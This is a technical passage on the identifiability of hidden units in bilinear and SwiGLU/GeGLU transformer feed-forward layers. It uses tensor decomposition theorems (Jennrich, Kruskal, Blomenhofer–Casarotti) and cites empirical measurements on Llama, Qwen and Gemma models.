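Pearce and colleagues base their analysis of bilinear layers on this formula. Each term has the form of a hidden unit with g = v = wᵢ and output weight λᵢ, so the eigendecomposition gives a set of hidden units that computes this output. No term involves a product of two different eigenvectors, and keeping only the k terms with the largest |λᵢ| gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

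If the eigenvalues all differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign. If two are equal, as with x₁² + x₂², any perpendicular pair in the plane of their eigenvectors works. If two are nearly equal, their eigenvectors are still unique up to sign, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. The eigenvectors of 1.01x₁² + 0.99x₂² point along the coordinate axes, while those of x₁² + 0.02x₁x₂ + x₂² point along the diagonals, even though the entries of the two interaction matrices differ by at most 0.01.

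Even a unique and stable eigendecomposition needn't match the layer's hidden units. Take the unit from earlier sections with g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1), and suppose that it is the only one that contributes to the output, with an output weight of 1. The output is x₂(x₁ + x₂), and its eigendecomposition is

1.21(0.38x₁ + 0.92x₂)² − 0.21(0.92x₁ − 0.38x₂)²

The eigendecomposition has split one unit into two terms, and neither term's direction lies along g or v. For any single unit, the symmetric matrix ½(gvᵀ + vgᵀ) has eigenvalues ½(g·v ± |g||v|), and its eigenvectors bisect the angles between the lines along g and v. The eigendecomposition recovers the original unit only when g and v are parallel. It recovers a whole set of units only if g and v are parallel within each unit and the directions of different units are perpendicular. If some eigenvalues are equal, the analyst must also happen to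 choose the same axes.

The layer's formula doesn't require perpendicular directions. Suppose we store 2x₁ in place of x₁ and halve the weights applied to it. The unit's two readings, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, keep their values for every input. But the dot product of the input with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue changes from a multiple of x₂ + 0.41x₁ to a multiple of x₂ + 0.47x₁. The eigendecomposition changes even though the function doesn't, because stretching a coordinate changes which directions count as perpendicular. In a transformer, there is some reason to prefer the ordinary notion of perpendicular, because normalization depends on the ordinary length of the residual stream. That gives an analyst a reason to choose the ordinary eigendecomposition, but it doesn't push the hidden units toward reading perpendicular directions.

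Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the condition has a drawback when the features that matter for an output aren't perpendicular. The eigendecomposition may then split one feature among several eigenvectors, which make sense only in combination.

### Why one output doesn't settle the question

Different outputs generally have different eigenvectors. In a layer with outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, for example, the first output has eigenvectors along the axes and the second along the diagonals, so together they use four directions. No pair of squares can produce both outputs, even if the directions need not be perpendicular. Leep and Sahajpal (2023), in *Pairs of Quadratic Forms over the Real Numbers*, survey the general problem of writing two forms with the same squares, which is called simultaneous diagonalization. Two hidden units are still enough for this layer, with one computing (x₁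 − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) for the first output and the other computing x₁x₂ for the second.

The difference is much larger in a real layer. For the language model with 1,024 inputs, eigendecomposing the interaction matrices of 1,024 output coordinates gives up to 1,048,576 squares. The layer computes the same outputs with 3,072 products, because every output uses the same units.

That sharing also restricts how the units can change. In the trade described above, each unit had one output weight, which we could absorb into its value weights. With many outputs, p₁ and p₂ are vectors, and the trade changes the layer's output by

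t(g₁·x)(g₂·x)(p₁ − p₂)

For nonzero gate weights and nonzero t, this is zero for every x only if p₁ = p₂. (Rescaling the units first can make p₁ and p₂ equal if they are parallel.) A trade that leaves one output unchanged therefore usually changes another. More complicated trades among many units might still leave every output unchanged.

The parameter count also reverses. The 1,024 interaction matrices together have about 537 million independent entries, while the layer's three sets of weights have only 9.4 million. This makes it plausible that all the outputs together determine the hidden units, but counting parameters can't prove it. For example, Michałek and colleagues collect results on writing typical polynomials in three variables as the shortest sum of powers of linear functions. The number of unknowns exactly equals the number of equations at both degree 5 and degree 7, but over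 the complex numbers the polynomial of degree 5 has one such decomposition and the polynomial of degree 7 has five.

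## Do several outputs together fix the hidden units?

For almost every choice of weights, the outputs of a bilinear layer together determine its hidden units, apart from their order, the scale of their weights and the swap of g and v. This remains true when the layer has several times as many units as outputs. Some exceptions, such as two units that read the same direction, are simple enough that a trained layer could come close to them.

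### Why a third dimension helps

A matrix doesn't determine the terms that add up to it. If M = AB, then M is the sum of the products of each column of A with the matching row of B. As in an attention head, we can replace A and B with AX and X⁻¹B for any invertible matrix X, which gives different terms with the same sum.

A bilinear layer has one interaction matrix for each output. Pearce and colleagues stack these matrices into a three-way array, the layer tensor, whose entry at position (k, i, j) is entry (i, j) of the matrix for output k. A rank decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of as few terms of the form a⊗b⊗c as possible, where a⊗b⊗c has entry aₖbᵢcⱼ at position (k, i, j). Inserting X and its inverse usually fails here, because the change must both cancel between the b and c vectors and leave each term with a single a vector.

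Robert Jennrich's argument for uniqueness needs only two outputs. Take two hidden units that compute the squares x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², with output weights (1, 3) and (1, 1). The layer's outputs are

y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)²

y₂ = 3x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)²

The interaction matrix Q₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q₂ has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Someone who knows only these two matrices can recover the units by computing Q₂Q₁⁻¹, which has rows (3, −2) and (0, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. These are the two units' input directions, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of that unit's two output weights.

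Let the reading vectors be the columns of a matrix A. Then Q₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and Q₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the output weights. Multiplying gives Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹, so the columns of A are eigenvectors of Q₂Q₁⁻¹. The reading vectors of any other pair of squares with the same outputs would also be eigenvectors of this matrix. Since its two eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and so are the squares.

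Unlike the eigendecomposition of a single interaction matrix, this method doesn't need perpendicular directions. The two directions here are 45 degrees apart.

### Kruskal's condition

Jennrich's argument requires linearly independent reading vectors, so it doesn't apply when there are more units than inputs. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal can cover that case. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k vectors from the list are linearly independent. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a k-rank of 2. If we replace the third vector with (2, 0), the k-rank drops to 1 because two of the vectors are now parallel, although the ordinary rank is still 2.

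Suppose a tensor is a sum of R terms a⊗b⊗c. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that no other R terms have the same sum if

k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2R + 2

where the three numbers on the left are the k-ranks of the a, b and c vectors. In the example, R is 2 and all three k-ranks are 2, so both sides equal 6. For random vectors with n entries, the k-rank is n or the number of vectors, whichever is smaller. A layer with four inputs and four outputs can therefore have five squared units and still satisfy the condition, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 2·5 + 2.

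Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply this theorem to networks whose activation function is a power, zʳ. With r = 2, each hidden unit is the square of one linear reading. They find that for such a layer with n inputs and n outputs, almost all weights are identifiable if it has at most (3n − 2)/2 units, or about one and a half units for each output. With a single output, their condition requires r to be at least 3, which fits the earlier finding that one output never fixes a set of two or more squares. They also find that a layer of this kind is identifiable only if no two reading vectors are parallel and every unit has a nonzero output weight. For a high enough power, these two conditions are also sufficient.

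### Products allow more alternatives than squares

The units of a bilinear layer don't have to be squares. The layer in the example can also compute its outputs with the units x₁² and x₂(2x₁ + x₂), whose output weights are (2, 4) and (1, 1). Jennrich's argument excludes every other pair of squares, but it doesn't exclude this pair.

Kruskal's theorem does not apply to products here, because the gate and value weights act on the same input x. If they acted on separate inputs, each unit would supply one term p⊗g⊗v. With a shared input, the layer's function determines only the symmetric part of each unit's matrix, ½(gvᵀ + vgᵀ). Unless g and v are parallel, this matrix has rank two, so each unit needs two terms, ½p⊗g⊗v and ½p⊗v⊗g, and R units become 2R terms. Every output vector then appears twice, so the output vectors have k-rank 1. The other two k-ranks are at most 2R each, so the total is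 at most 4R + 1. The theorem requires at least 4R + 2, so its condition fails for every layer of this kind.

The solution is to keep each unit's matrix whole and look for a decomposition whose terms each combine one output vector with one low-rank matrix. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) credits this idea to Lieven De Lathauwer, who developed it for separating mixed signals. If the outputs determine each unit's matrix, they also determine its g and v up to scale and order, because a product of two linear functions factors in only one way.

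*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) collects the known results for such block terms and adds new ones. One of the older results, an extension of Jennrich's argument, is that the decomposition is unique if no two output vectors are parallel and all 2R gate and value vectors are linearly independent. When the 2R vectors also span the whole input space, each eigenvalue of Q₂Q₁⁻¹ appears twice, and its eigenvectors span the plane containing one unit's g and v. (If they span less, we can restrict both matrices to their span.) Two outputs are enough, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and two outputs can have up to 2,048 identifiable units. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, however, this result covers at most half as many units as outputs.

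Another older result has the form of Kruskal's condition, but it replaces the k-ranks of the gate and value vectors with k′, the largest number such that the reading vectors of any k′ units are linearly independent. If k_p + 2k′ ≥ 2R + 2, the outputs determine all the output vectors. The theorem guarantees that they also determine the rest of the weights only when the output vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible with more units than outputs.

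Some of Domanov and De Lathauwer's new results allow more terms than outputs. For example, they guarantee a unique decomposition of a random 8 × 8 × 50 array into 48 terms, all but one of the simple form a⊗b⊗c. But these results require one side of the array to be much longer than another, and they treat the array's last two sides as independent. In a layer tensor, those two sides have equal length and contain the same g and v vectors. For an array with 4,096 entries along each side, none of Domanov and De Lathauwer's tabulated bounds exceeds 4,096 terms of this kind.

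### A theorem for almost all weights

A more recent theorem goes much further, but it covers almost all weights without giving a condition that we can check for particular ones. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, study sums of terms from any family that keeps its form under a suitable group of transformations. A bilinear layer fits this description because a change of basis for the inputs or outputs turns every possible unit into another possible unit.

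Let N be the number of free parameters in one unit. With n inputs and n outputs, the three vectors have 3n entries, and two rescalings of the vectors leave the unit unchanged, so N = 3n − 2. Let D = n · n(n + 1)/2 be the number of independent entries in the layer tensor. If R units are identifiable, their RN parameters must be independent, so R can't exceed D/N. Blomenhofer and Casarotti prove that the parameters are independent, for almost all weights, whenever R is at most D/N − N.

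Their proof adds the units one at a time. Small changes to a unit's weights can move the layer tensor in N independent directions. If two units share some of these directions, a change to one can compensate for a change to the other. Blomenhofer and Casarotti show that once a new unit's directions overlap with those of the earlier units, the overlap must grow by at least one dimension with each further unit until the units' directions fill the D-dimensional space. This takes at most N more units. But filling the space requires at least D/N units, so the overlap can't begin before there are about D/N − N units.

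Independent parameters rule out continuous families of alternatives but not isolated ones. To rule out isolated alternatives, Blomenhofer and Casarotti use Massarenti and Mella's theorem that almost every sum of m terms has only one decomposition if the parameters of m + 1 terms are still independent. The theorem also requires the N directions to determine the unit up to finitely many choices, which they do for bilinear units. Both theorems are about complex weights, but the conclusion also holds for real weights, because any real alternative is also a complex one and the exceptional weights satisfy polynomial equations that almost no real weights satisfy.

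### A layer the size of Llama's

The feed-forward layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model have 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 14,336 hidden units, so N is 12,286 and D is about 34.4 billion. The layers use SwiGLU, but if they were bilinear, the following limits would apply.

| Result | What it excludes | Largest number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Jennrich argument (Domanov and De Lathauwer) | other sets of products | 2,048 |
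| Kruskal-type condition for products (Domanov and De Lathauwer) | other sets of products | 4,094 |
| Kruskal's condition for squares (Usevich and colleagues) | other sets of squares | 6,143 |
| Theorem for almost all weights (Blomenhofer and Casarotti) | other sets of products | about 2,785,000 |
| Parameter count, D/N | nothing | about 2,797,000 |

With 14,336 units, Kruskal's condition fails for any weights, because it requires the three k-ranks to add up to at least 28,674 and they add up to at most 12,288. The units could still be uniquely determined, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

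Counting parameters, by contrast, can show that the outputs don't fix the hidden units but can't prove that they do, as the previous section explained. Above 2.797 million units, there are more free parameters than equations, so the outputs can't fix the units.

The theorem for almost all weights fills most of this gap. If we drew the weights of a bilinear layer of this size at random, its 14,336 units would be identifiable with probability 1, and this would still hold with almost 200 times as many units. The theorem also applies at the size of the language model in the previous section, whose layer really is bilinear. That layer has 3,072 units, and the theorem's limit for 1,024 inputs and outputs is about 172,000.

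Even this is not a proof for a trained layer, because training moves the weights a long way from their random starting values in a systematic direction, and could move them to or near one of the exceptions. In principle, we could check a particular layer by calculating how its tensor responds to small changes in the weights. If all the responses are independent, apart from the known rescalings, no continuous family of alternatives passes through those weights, though a separate alternative could still exist elsewhere. For the Llama-sized layer, this calculation involves a matrix with 176 million independent columns and 34 billion rows.

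### Which weights leave a choice

The simplest exception is a pair of units with parallel output vectors, for which the trade from the previous section leaves every output unchanged.

Most other simple exceptions follow from an exchange rule. Let qᵣ be the product (gᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x), and suppose that a weighted sum of several units' products, w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, equals a product q′ of two linear functions. Then a single hidden unit can compute q′, and it can replace any unit that has a nonzero weight in the sum. To replace unit 1, we give the new unit the output vector p₁/w₁ and subtract (wᵣ/w₁)p₁ from the output vector of every other unit r. The layer's outputs don't change. For block terms, Domanov and De Lathauwer list the matching requirement that every mixture of two or more matrices must have a higher rank than any matrix in it.

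**Shared reading vectors.** If two units have the same g, any mixture of their products is again a product, because (g·x)(v₁·x) + t(g·x)(v₂·x) = (g·x)((v₁ + tv₂)·x). Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁x₃. The obvious units are x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, but x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) work just as well, with output weights (½, ½) and (½, −½). In general, k units that share a reading vector contribute (g·x)Mx, where M is the matrix p₁v₁ᵀ + … + pₖvₖᵀ. This brings back the freedom of ordinary matrices, since any other way to write M as a sum of k terms gives another valid set of units. We can multiply the vector of these k hidden activations by any invertible matrix, including a rotation, and correct for it in the output weights. Within such a group, the hidden units have no privileged basis. (An activation function doesn't remove this freedom if it acts on the shared reading.)

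**Pairs of squares.** Two units that compute squares, a² and b², are also ambiguous, because for every t above zero,

p₁a² + p₂b² = (p₁ + p₂/t)a² − (p₂/t)(a² − tb²)

and a² − tb² is the product (a − √t·b)(a + √t·b). The alternative in the earlier example, x₁² and x₂(2x₁ + x₂), is the case t = 1. This exception needs at least two units in which g and v are parallel.

**Readings in one plane.** In the previous section's layer with outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, we can rotate the two hidden activations by any angle, even though the two units share no reading vector, compute no squares and have perpendicular output vectors. Every mixture of the two products depends only on x₁ and x₂ and takes both positive and negative values, so it always factors into two linear terms. For example, their sum is (x₁ − 0.41x₂)(x₁ + 2.41x₂).

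Some exceptions leave only a few alternatives instead of a continuous family. Suppose the outputs are x₁² − x₃² and x₂² − x₃². Each is a product, so two units are enough. Their difference, x₁² − x₂², is also a product. Domanov and De Lathauwer point out that when there are no more terms than outputs, finding the decomposition means finding a basis of low-rank matrices within the space that the outputs span. Here that space contains exactly three products, up to scale, and any two of them form a basis, so exactly three pairs of units compute this layer.

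If R − 1 units can compute the layer's function, then R units can do it in infinitely many ways. For example, we can replace one unit with two copies of it and divide its output vector between them in any proportion. Usevich and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for every hidden layer of a deep polynomial network. A layer can therefore be identifiable only if it uses as few units as its function allows.

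### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication shows that a useful function can be an exception even when no two units look alike. Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of A by a weighted sum of the entries of B. A bilinear layer whose input lists the eight entries of A and B can therefore compute the four entries of AB with seven hidden units.

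For any invertible 2-by-2 matrix X, AB equals (AX)(X⁻¹B). If we apply Strassen's method to AX and X⁻¹B, we get the same four outputs from seven units with different gate and value weights. X can vary continuously, so these sets of seven units form a continuous family. We could not infer this from a parameter count, because the seven units have 126 free parameters (18 each), fewer than the layer tensor's 144 independent entries.

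The ambiguity comes from a symmetry of the function. The product AB is the same whichever basis is used for the space between A and B, and each set of seven units amounts to an arbitrary choice of basis. If a network learned an operation like this, its neurons could be hard to interpret, even though almost every other layer of the same size would have identifiable units.

### When the weights are close to an exception

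Weights that lie exactly on an exception are unlikely in a trained network, but weights near one cause much the same problem. For example, the squares x₁² and x₂² with output weights (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) have output vectors that aren't parallel, so Jennrich's argument recovers both squares exactly. However, an error of 0.005 in each of the two off-diagonal entries of Q₂ turns the recovered directions by 22.5 degrees. The units are mathematically identifiable, but recovering them requires knowing the outputs to better than half a percent.

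Something similar happens when two units almost share a reading vector. Suppose the two units in the earlier example compute x₁x₂ and (x₁ + 0.01x₄)x₃. The alternatives x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) no longer match the layer exactly, but the error is just 0.01x₃x₄. On typical inputs, the training loss would differ little between the two pairs, and an analyst would have little reason to prefer either. A layer like this is still fully identifiable under the uniqueness theorems, so they give only an upper bound on how firmly its function fixes its units in practice.

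Recovering the units from the function may be impractical even when they are well separated. Where the extended Jennrich argument applies, recovery takes little more than one eigendecomposition. Domanov and De Lathauwer's algorithm handles harder cases, but the number of operations it takes grows as the eighth power of n when all three sides of the tensor have length n. For n = 4,096, that is about 10²⁹ operations. An analyst who has the weights doesn't need to recover the units this way.

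### Networks with several layers

The results so far assume that we can observe a layer's inputs and outputs. In a transformer we can, because the residual stream is available between layers. If we know only the whole network's function, new ambiguities can appear. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers, where each layer on its own has a unique set of squared units but the whole network doesn't. The outputs are (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares the results. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and combines the results to get x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It then squares these to get the first output and (2x₁x₂)², and subtracts to get the second output, since (x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)².

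Usevich and colleagues prove that almost all weights of a deep polynomial network have at most finitely many alternatives, provided that each hidden layer passes a test much like the one for a single layer. They conjecture that almost all weights in fact have none. Their networks have no residual connections or attention, so neither the theorem nor the conjecture applies directly to a bilinear transformer.

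### ReLU layers have exceptions too

A ReLU layer's function doesn't always determine its units either. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), two ReLU units with input weights g and −g and output weights p and −p together compute the linear function (g·x)p. Two such pairs compute a product of two matrices applied to x, so inserting an invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between the factors can change the units without changing the function.

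Outside such cases, a ReLU unit is easy to locate. The layer's output has a crease wherever g·x = 0, and as x crosses it, the matrix of the layer's slopes changes by pgᵀ. If no two units have parallel input weights, every unit has its own crease, and the change in slope there reveals g and p up to scale. The only thing left to determine is the side on which the unit is active. Switching sides changes the output by a linear function, so it goes unnoticed only if several switches cancel. For example, if three units have the same output weights and their readings a, b and c always add up to zero, then

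ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) = ReLU(−a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(−c)

This argument works for a ReLU layer of any width, where each unit can be identified from the layer's behavior near that unit's crease. A bilinear unit has no crease because its product is smooth everywhere. When the function determines the unit, the information that identifies it is spread across the coefficients of all the outputs.

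## Does a Swish or GELU gate fix the hidden units more firmly?

A Swish or GELU gate rules out almost all the alternative sets of hidden units that could compute exactly the same function in a bilinear layer. Apart from a few special cases, only one set of hidden units computes a given SwiGLU or GeGLU function, however many units the layer has. But the gate is almost linear when its pre-activations stay close to zero or stay large and positive, and on such inputs other sets of units can produce nearly the same outputs. So how firmly the gate fixes a trained model's units depends partly on the inputs the layer receives.

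### Splitting the layer into an even and an odd part

The logistic sigmoid equals ½ + ½tanh(z/2), so Swish is the sum of a linear term and a term that has the same value at z and −z:

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

GELU splits in the same way, with the error function in place of tanh:

GELU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·erf(z/√2)

Both tanh and erf rise smoothly from −1 to 1 and pass through zero at z = 0. Multiplying the Swish formula by the value reading gives the activation of a SwiGLU unit:

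h = ½(g·x)(v·x) + ½(g·x)·tanh(g·x/2)·(v·x)

The first term is half a bilinear unit, so it has the same value at x and −x. The second term changes sign when x is replaced by −x, because v·x changes sign and (g·x)·tanh(g·x/2) stays the same.

The average of the layer's outputs at x and −x is therefore ½Σᵢ(gᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x)pᵢ, which is exactly a bilinear layer with halved output weights. We can call this the even part of the layer. The rest, which changes sign with x, is the odd part, and it contains all the nonlinearity of the gate. (The split requires a layer without biases.)

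In the numerical example from the first section, the SwiGLU unit had activations of 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x, which average to 3, half the bilinear unit's value of 6. The GeGLU activations of 5.86 and 0.14 also average to 3. So do the ReGLU activations of 6 and 0, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. With the same weights, these three layers have the same even part and differ only in their odd parts.

### What the odd part rules out

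The even part has all the freedom of a bilinear layer, so only the odd part can exclude further alternatives. Take the function x₁² + x₂², which a bilinear layer can compute with the units x₁² and x₂², or with x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂(x₂ − 2x₁). Passing the first factor of each product through Swish gives these totals:

| Hidden units | At (3, 1) | At (−3, −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x₁)x₁ and Swish(x₂)x₂ | 9.30 | 0.70 | 5 |
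| Swish(x₁)(x₁ + 2x₂) and Swish(x₂)(x₂ − 2x₁) | 10.63 | −0.63 | 5 |

The averages still agree, but the outputs no longer do. The second row comes from the trade described earlier, which adds tg₂ to v₁ and subtracts tg₁ from v₂ when two units have the same output weights. In a SwiGLU layer, this trade changes the total by

t(g₁·x)(g₂·x)(s(g₁·x) − s(g₂·x))

For nonzero t and nonzero gate weights, this is zero for every x only if g₁ = g₂, so sharing an output vector is no longer enough for two units to mix.

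Swapping g and v also changes the activation. In the numerical example, the activation at x goes from 5.28 to 5.72, although the even part is still 3. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) attributes this to where the activation function is applied. If a layer applied it to the product, as σ((g·x)(v·x)), neither swapping g and v nor doubling one and halving the other would change the result.

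A more general argument covers every possible set of units. Suppose all the weight vectors are nonzero and no two units have equal or opposite gate weights.

1. Choose an input x and multiply it by a number t. The odd part of the output becomes ½Σᵢk(t gᵢ·x)(t vᵢ·x)pᵢ, where k(z) = z·tanh(z/2).
2. The function k expands into an endless series of even powers, z²/2 − z⁴/24 + z⁶/240 − …. The coefficient of each odd power t²ᵐ⁺¹ in the output is therefore a known constant times Σᵢ(gᵢ·x)²ᵐ(vᵢ·x)pᵢ.
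3. As m grows, the unit with the largest |gᵢ·x| dominates this sum. The growth rate gives |gᵢ·x| for that unit, and the remaining factor gives (vᵢ·x)pᵢ. After we subtract its terms, the unit with the next largest gate reading dominates, and so on through all the units.
4. For almost every x, the function thus determines the list of values |gᵢ·x| and the contribution that goes with each. Any other set with the same number of units must produce the same lists. It must therefore have the same gate weights up to sign, and the same v and p up to the usual rescaling.

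The argument also works for GELU, since z·erf(z/√2) has an infinite power series too. It proves uniqueness but would not work as a practical method, because tiny errors in the outputs would obscure the high-power terms.

Only the signs of the gate weights remain open, and the even part settles these. Reversing gᵢ without changing vᵢ or pᵢ leaves the odd part alone and reverses the unit's term in the even part. The reversal therefore goes unnoticed only when several units change together and their bilinear terms add up to zero. For example,

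Swish(x₁)x₂ − Swish(x₂)x₁ = Swish(−x₁)x₂ − Swish(−x₂)x₁

A ReLU layer has a similar exception, in which several units switch their active sides at once and the resulting changes cancel. For almost all weights, no such cancellation is possible.

This result is much stronger than the one for bilinear layers. It has no upper limit on the number of units. A single output is enough to fix the units if every unit contributes to it, whereas a single output of a bilinear layer usually leaves infinitely many choices of units. The pairs of squares, the readings in one plane and the family of matrix-multiplication methods are no longer exceptions, because they all need new gate directions.

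### Which alternatives survive

Hidden units with identical gate weights can still mix as they do in a bilinear layer, because the activation function gives them the same gate value. In SwiGLU and GeGLU, their gate weight vectors must have the same length and direction, but in ReGLU they only need the same direction.

In a bilinear layer, we can mix two hidden units that share value weights, such as x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. We can't do the same with Swish(x₁)x₃ and Swish(x₂)x₃ in a SwiGLU layer, because Swish(x₁) + Swish(x₂) isn't Swish of any single linear function of the input.

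Opposite gates bring back a larger freedom. Subtracting the two versions of the Swish formula gives

Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z

so a unit with weights g, v and p and another with weights −g, v and −p together contribute exactly (g·x)(v·x)p. The same identity holds for GELU. A SwiGLU layer with 2R units can therefore compute every function that a bilinear layer with R units can, and it inherits all the ambiguities of that function. Four SwiGLU units can compute x₁² + x₂², for instance, along any pair of perpendicular axes. The formula of a gated layer therefore can't guarantee that its function fixes its units. The guarantee also depends on the weights.

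Exactly equal or opposite gates would be a coincidence in a trained layer, but many nearly parallel ones would be a warning sign. Shi and Fu give indirect evidence of how common nearly parallel gates are in a small Qwen model. They linked any two of a layer's 3,072 units if the absolute cosine between their recovered gate directions was above 0.45, so nearly opposite gates were linked too. Most groups contained one unit, and the largest contained about 100. They present this as a property of the Qwen model, so other models may differ.

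### How nonlinear the gate is in practice

In a SwiGLU unit, the size of the odd part relative to the even part is tanh(|g·x|/2). In a GeGLU unit it is erf(|g·x|/√2). This ratio is always 0 in a bilinear unit and 1 in a ReGLU unit, so the two smooth gates fall between them:

| Size of gate reading | SwiGLU | GeGLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
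| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When the gate reading is small, such as 0.1, the unit is almost bilinear, with half the usual output weight. A SwiGLU layer can therefore approximate any bilinear layer of the same width. If we multiply g by a small number ε and p by 2/ε, the unit contributes nearly (g·x)(v·x)p. With ε = 0.01 and an original gate reading of 3, the error is 1.5%. The exact uniqueness result still applies to such a layer, but it depends on differences that would hardly affect the training loss.

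When the gate reading g·x is far from zero, a SwiGLU unit behaves like a ReGLU unit. It is nearly off if the reading is strongly negative and nearly bilinear if it is strongly positive. A ReGLU unit has a crease where g·x = 0, like a ReLU unit, but the change in slope there is (v·x)pgᵀ instead of pgᵀ, so the crease disappears where v·x is also zero. Swish spreads the crease over a band, with the sigmoid rising from 0.1 to 0.9 as g·x goes from −2.2 to 2.2. The longer g is, the narrower this band is in input space.

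If a group of units always had large positive gate pre-activations, those values would never cross the bend in the activation function near zero, and the group would act as a bilinear layer. A wide range of gate pre-activations on both sides of zero fixes the units most firmly.

Measurements suggest that trained models use such a range, though none is conclusive. In *Mixture-of-Channels*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted gate readings from several layers of LLaMA-2 and found that about 70% were negative. They conclude that only about 30% of the units are active on a typical token. However, Swish maps every negative number to a value between −0.28 and 0, so a small output could come from a reading of −0.1, where the gate is nearly linear, or from −10, where it is shut.

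*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* measures how much the larger readings matter in two small language models. Readings above 0.88 made up only 2.7% of all readings in a model with 9 million parameters and 5.0% in one with 30 million, but the corresponding hidden activations supplied 49% and 55% of the total squared size of all hidden activations. Counting readings therefore understates how much the few units with open gates contribute.

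A strongly active unit is close to bilinear when its gate is positive. Swish can't go below −0.28, so a unit can reach a large activation with a negative gate only if its value reading is very large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) accordingly treats the neurons of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as approximately bilinear at high activation. This approximation doesn't restore the freedom to redefine a unit, because the layer with the redefined unit must also match the original on all the inputs that close the gate.

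*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies tokens on which a few coordinates of the residual stream become enormous. It finds that, for these tokens, Swish leaves the gate pre-activations almost unchanged in the relevant layers of Llama 2 7B, so each of those layers acts as a quadratic form.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison for six models, using the first tokens of random sequences, and finds that the approximation holds reasonably well only for LLaMA-2-7B. In that model, the vector of Swish outputs has a cosine of 0.97 with the vector of gate readings and is 0.81 times as long. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine is 0.23 and the length ratio is 0.16. Multiplying a model's cosine by its length ratio gives roughly the average of s(g·x), weighted by the square of the gate reading. Purely linear behavior near zero would give 0.5. The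 product is about 0.79 for LLaMA-2-7B, so most of its large readings are positive. It is about 0.04 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the large readings there are mostly negative and the gate shuts those units.

### One-sided gates and two-sided values

The two readings of a SwiGLU unit, g·x and v·x, play different roles, unlike those of a bilinear unit. A bilinear unit can be strongly active with any combination of signs for the two readings. A SwiGLU unit is normally strongly active only when g·x is positive, and v·x, which can have either sign, then sets the sign of the activation. A ReLU unit has a single reading and is active only when that reading is positive, so it can only add its output direction, never subtract it.

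The gate is one-sided, so it distinguishes g from −g, as a ReLU does, but the sign of v is still a convention. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron into two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, before comparing neurons with features learned by other methods.

Swish dips below zero, so it isn't completely one-sided. When the gate reading is slightly negative, the unit's activation is small and has the opposite sign to v·x. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tests whether this matters, using neurons whose output distributions are far from normal. Reversing the sign of the negative Swish outputs in the top 2% of these neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. This did more damage than setting those outputs to zero.

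A ReLU gate would have set all these outputs to zero, so the result is evidence against treating trained SwiGLU units as slightly smoothed ReGLU units. The size of the damage is harder to interpret, because reversing the outputs gives later layers combinations of activations that did not occur in training. Those combinations could be harmful even if the original dip carried little information.

### Recovering the units of real layers

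Shi and Fu's August 2026 study is the most direct test of whether the functions of real gated layers determine their gates. It used layers from trained models, with outputs computed at high precision.

| Model | Part of the layer tested | Median output error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (SwiGLU), six layers | all 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | 0.000004% to 0.0009% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (SwiGLU), one layer | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.2% |
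| Gemma-3-1B (GeGLU), one layer | all 1,152 inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

In the Llama test, all 8,192 recovered gate directions had the correct sign and a cosine similarity of at least 0.99993 with the real ones.

The Llama result is especially informative because a bilinear layer with the same dimensions couldn't have identifiable units. With 256 inputs and 128 outputs, its layer tensor would have about 4.2 million independent entries, while 8,192 bilinear units would have about 5.2 million free parameters, so at least a million parameters could vary without changing the function. In the Llama layer, the odd part supplied enough additional information to determine every gate.

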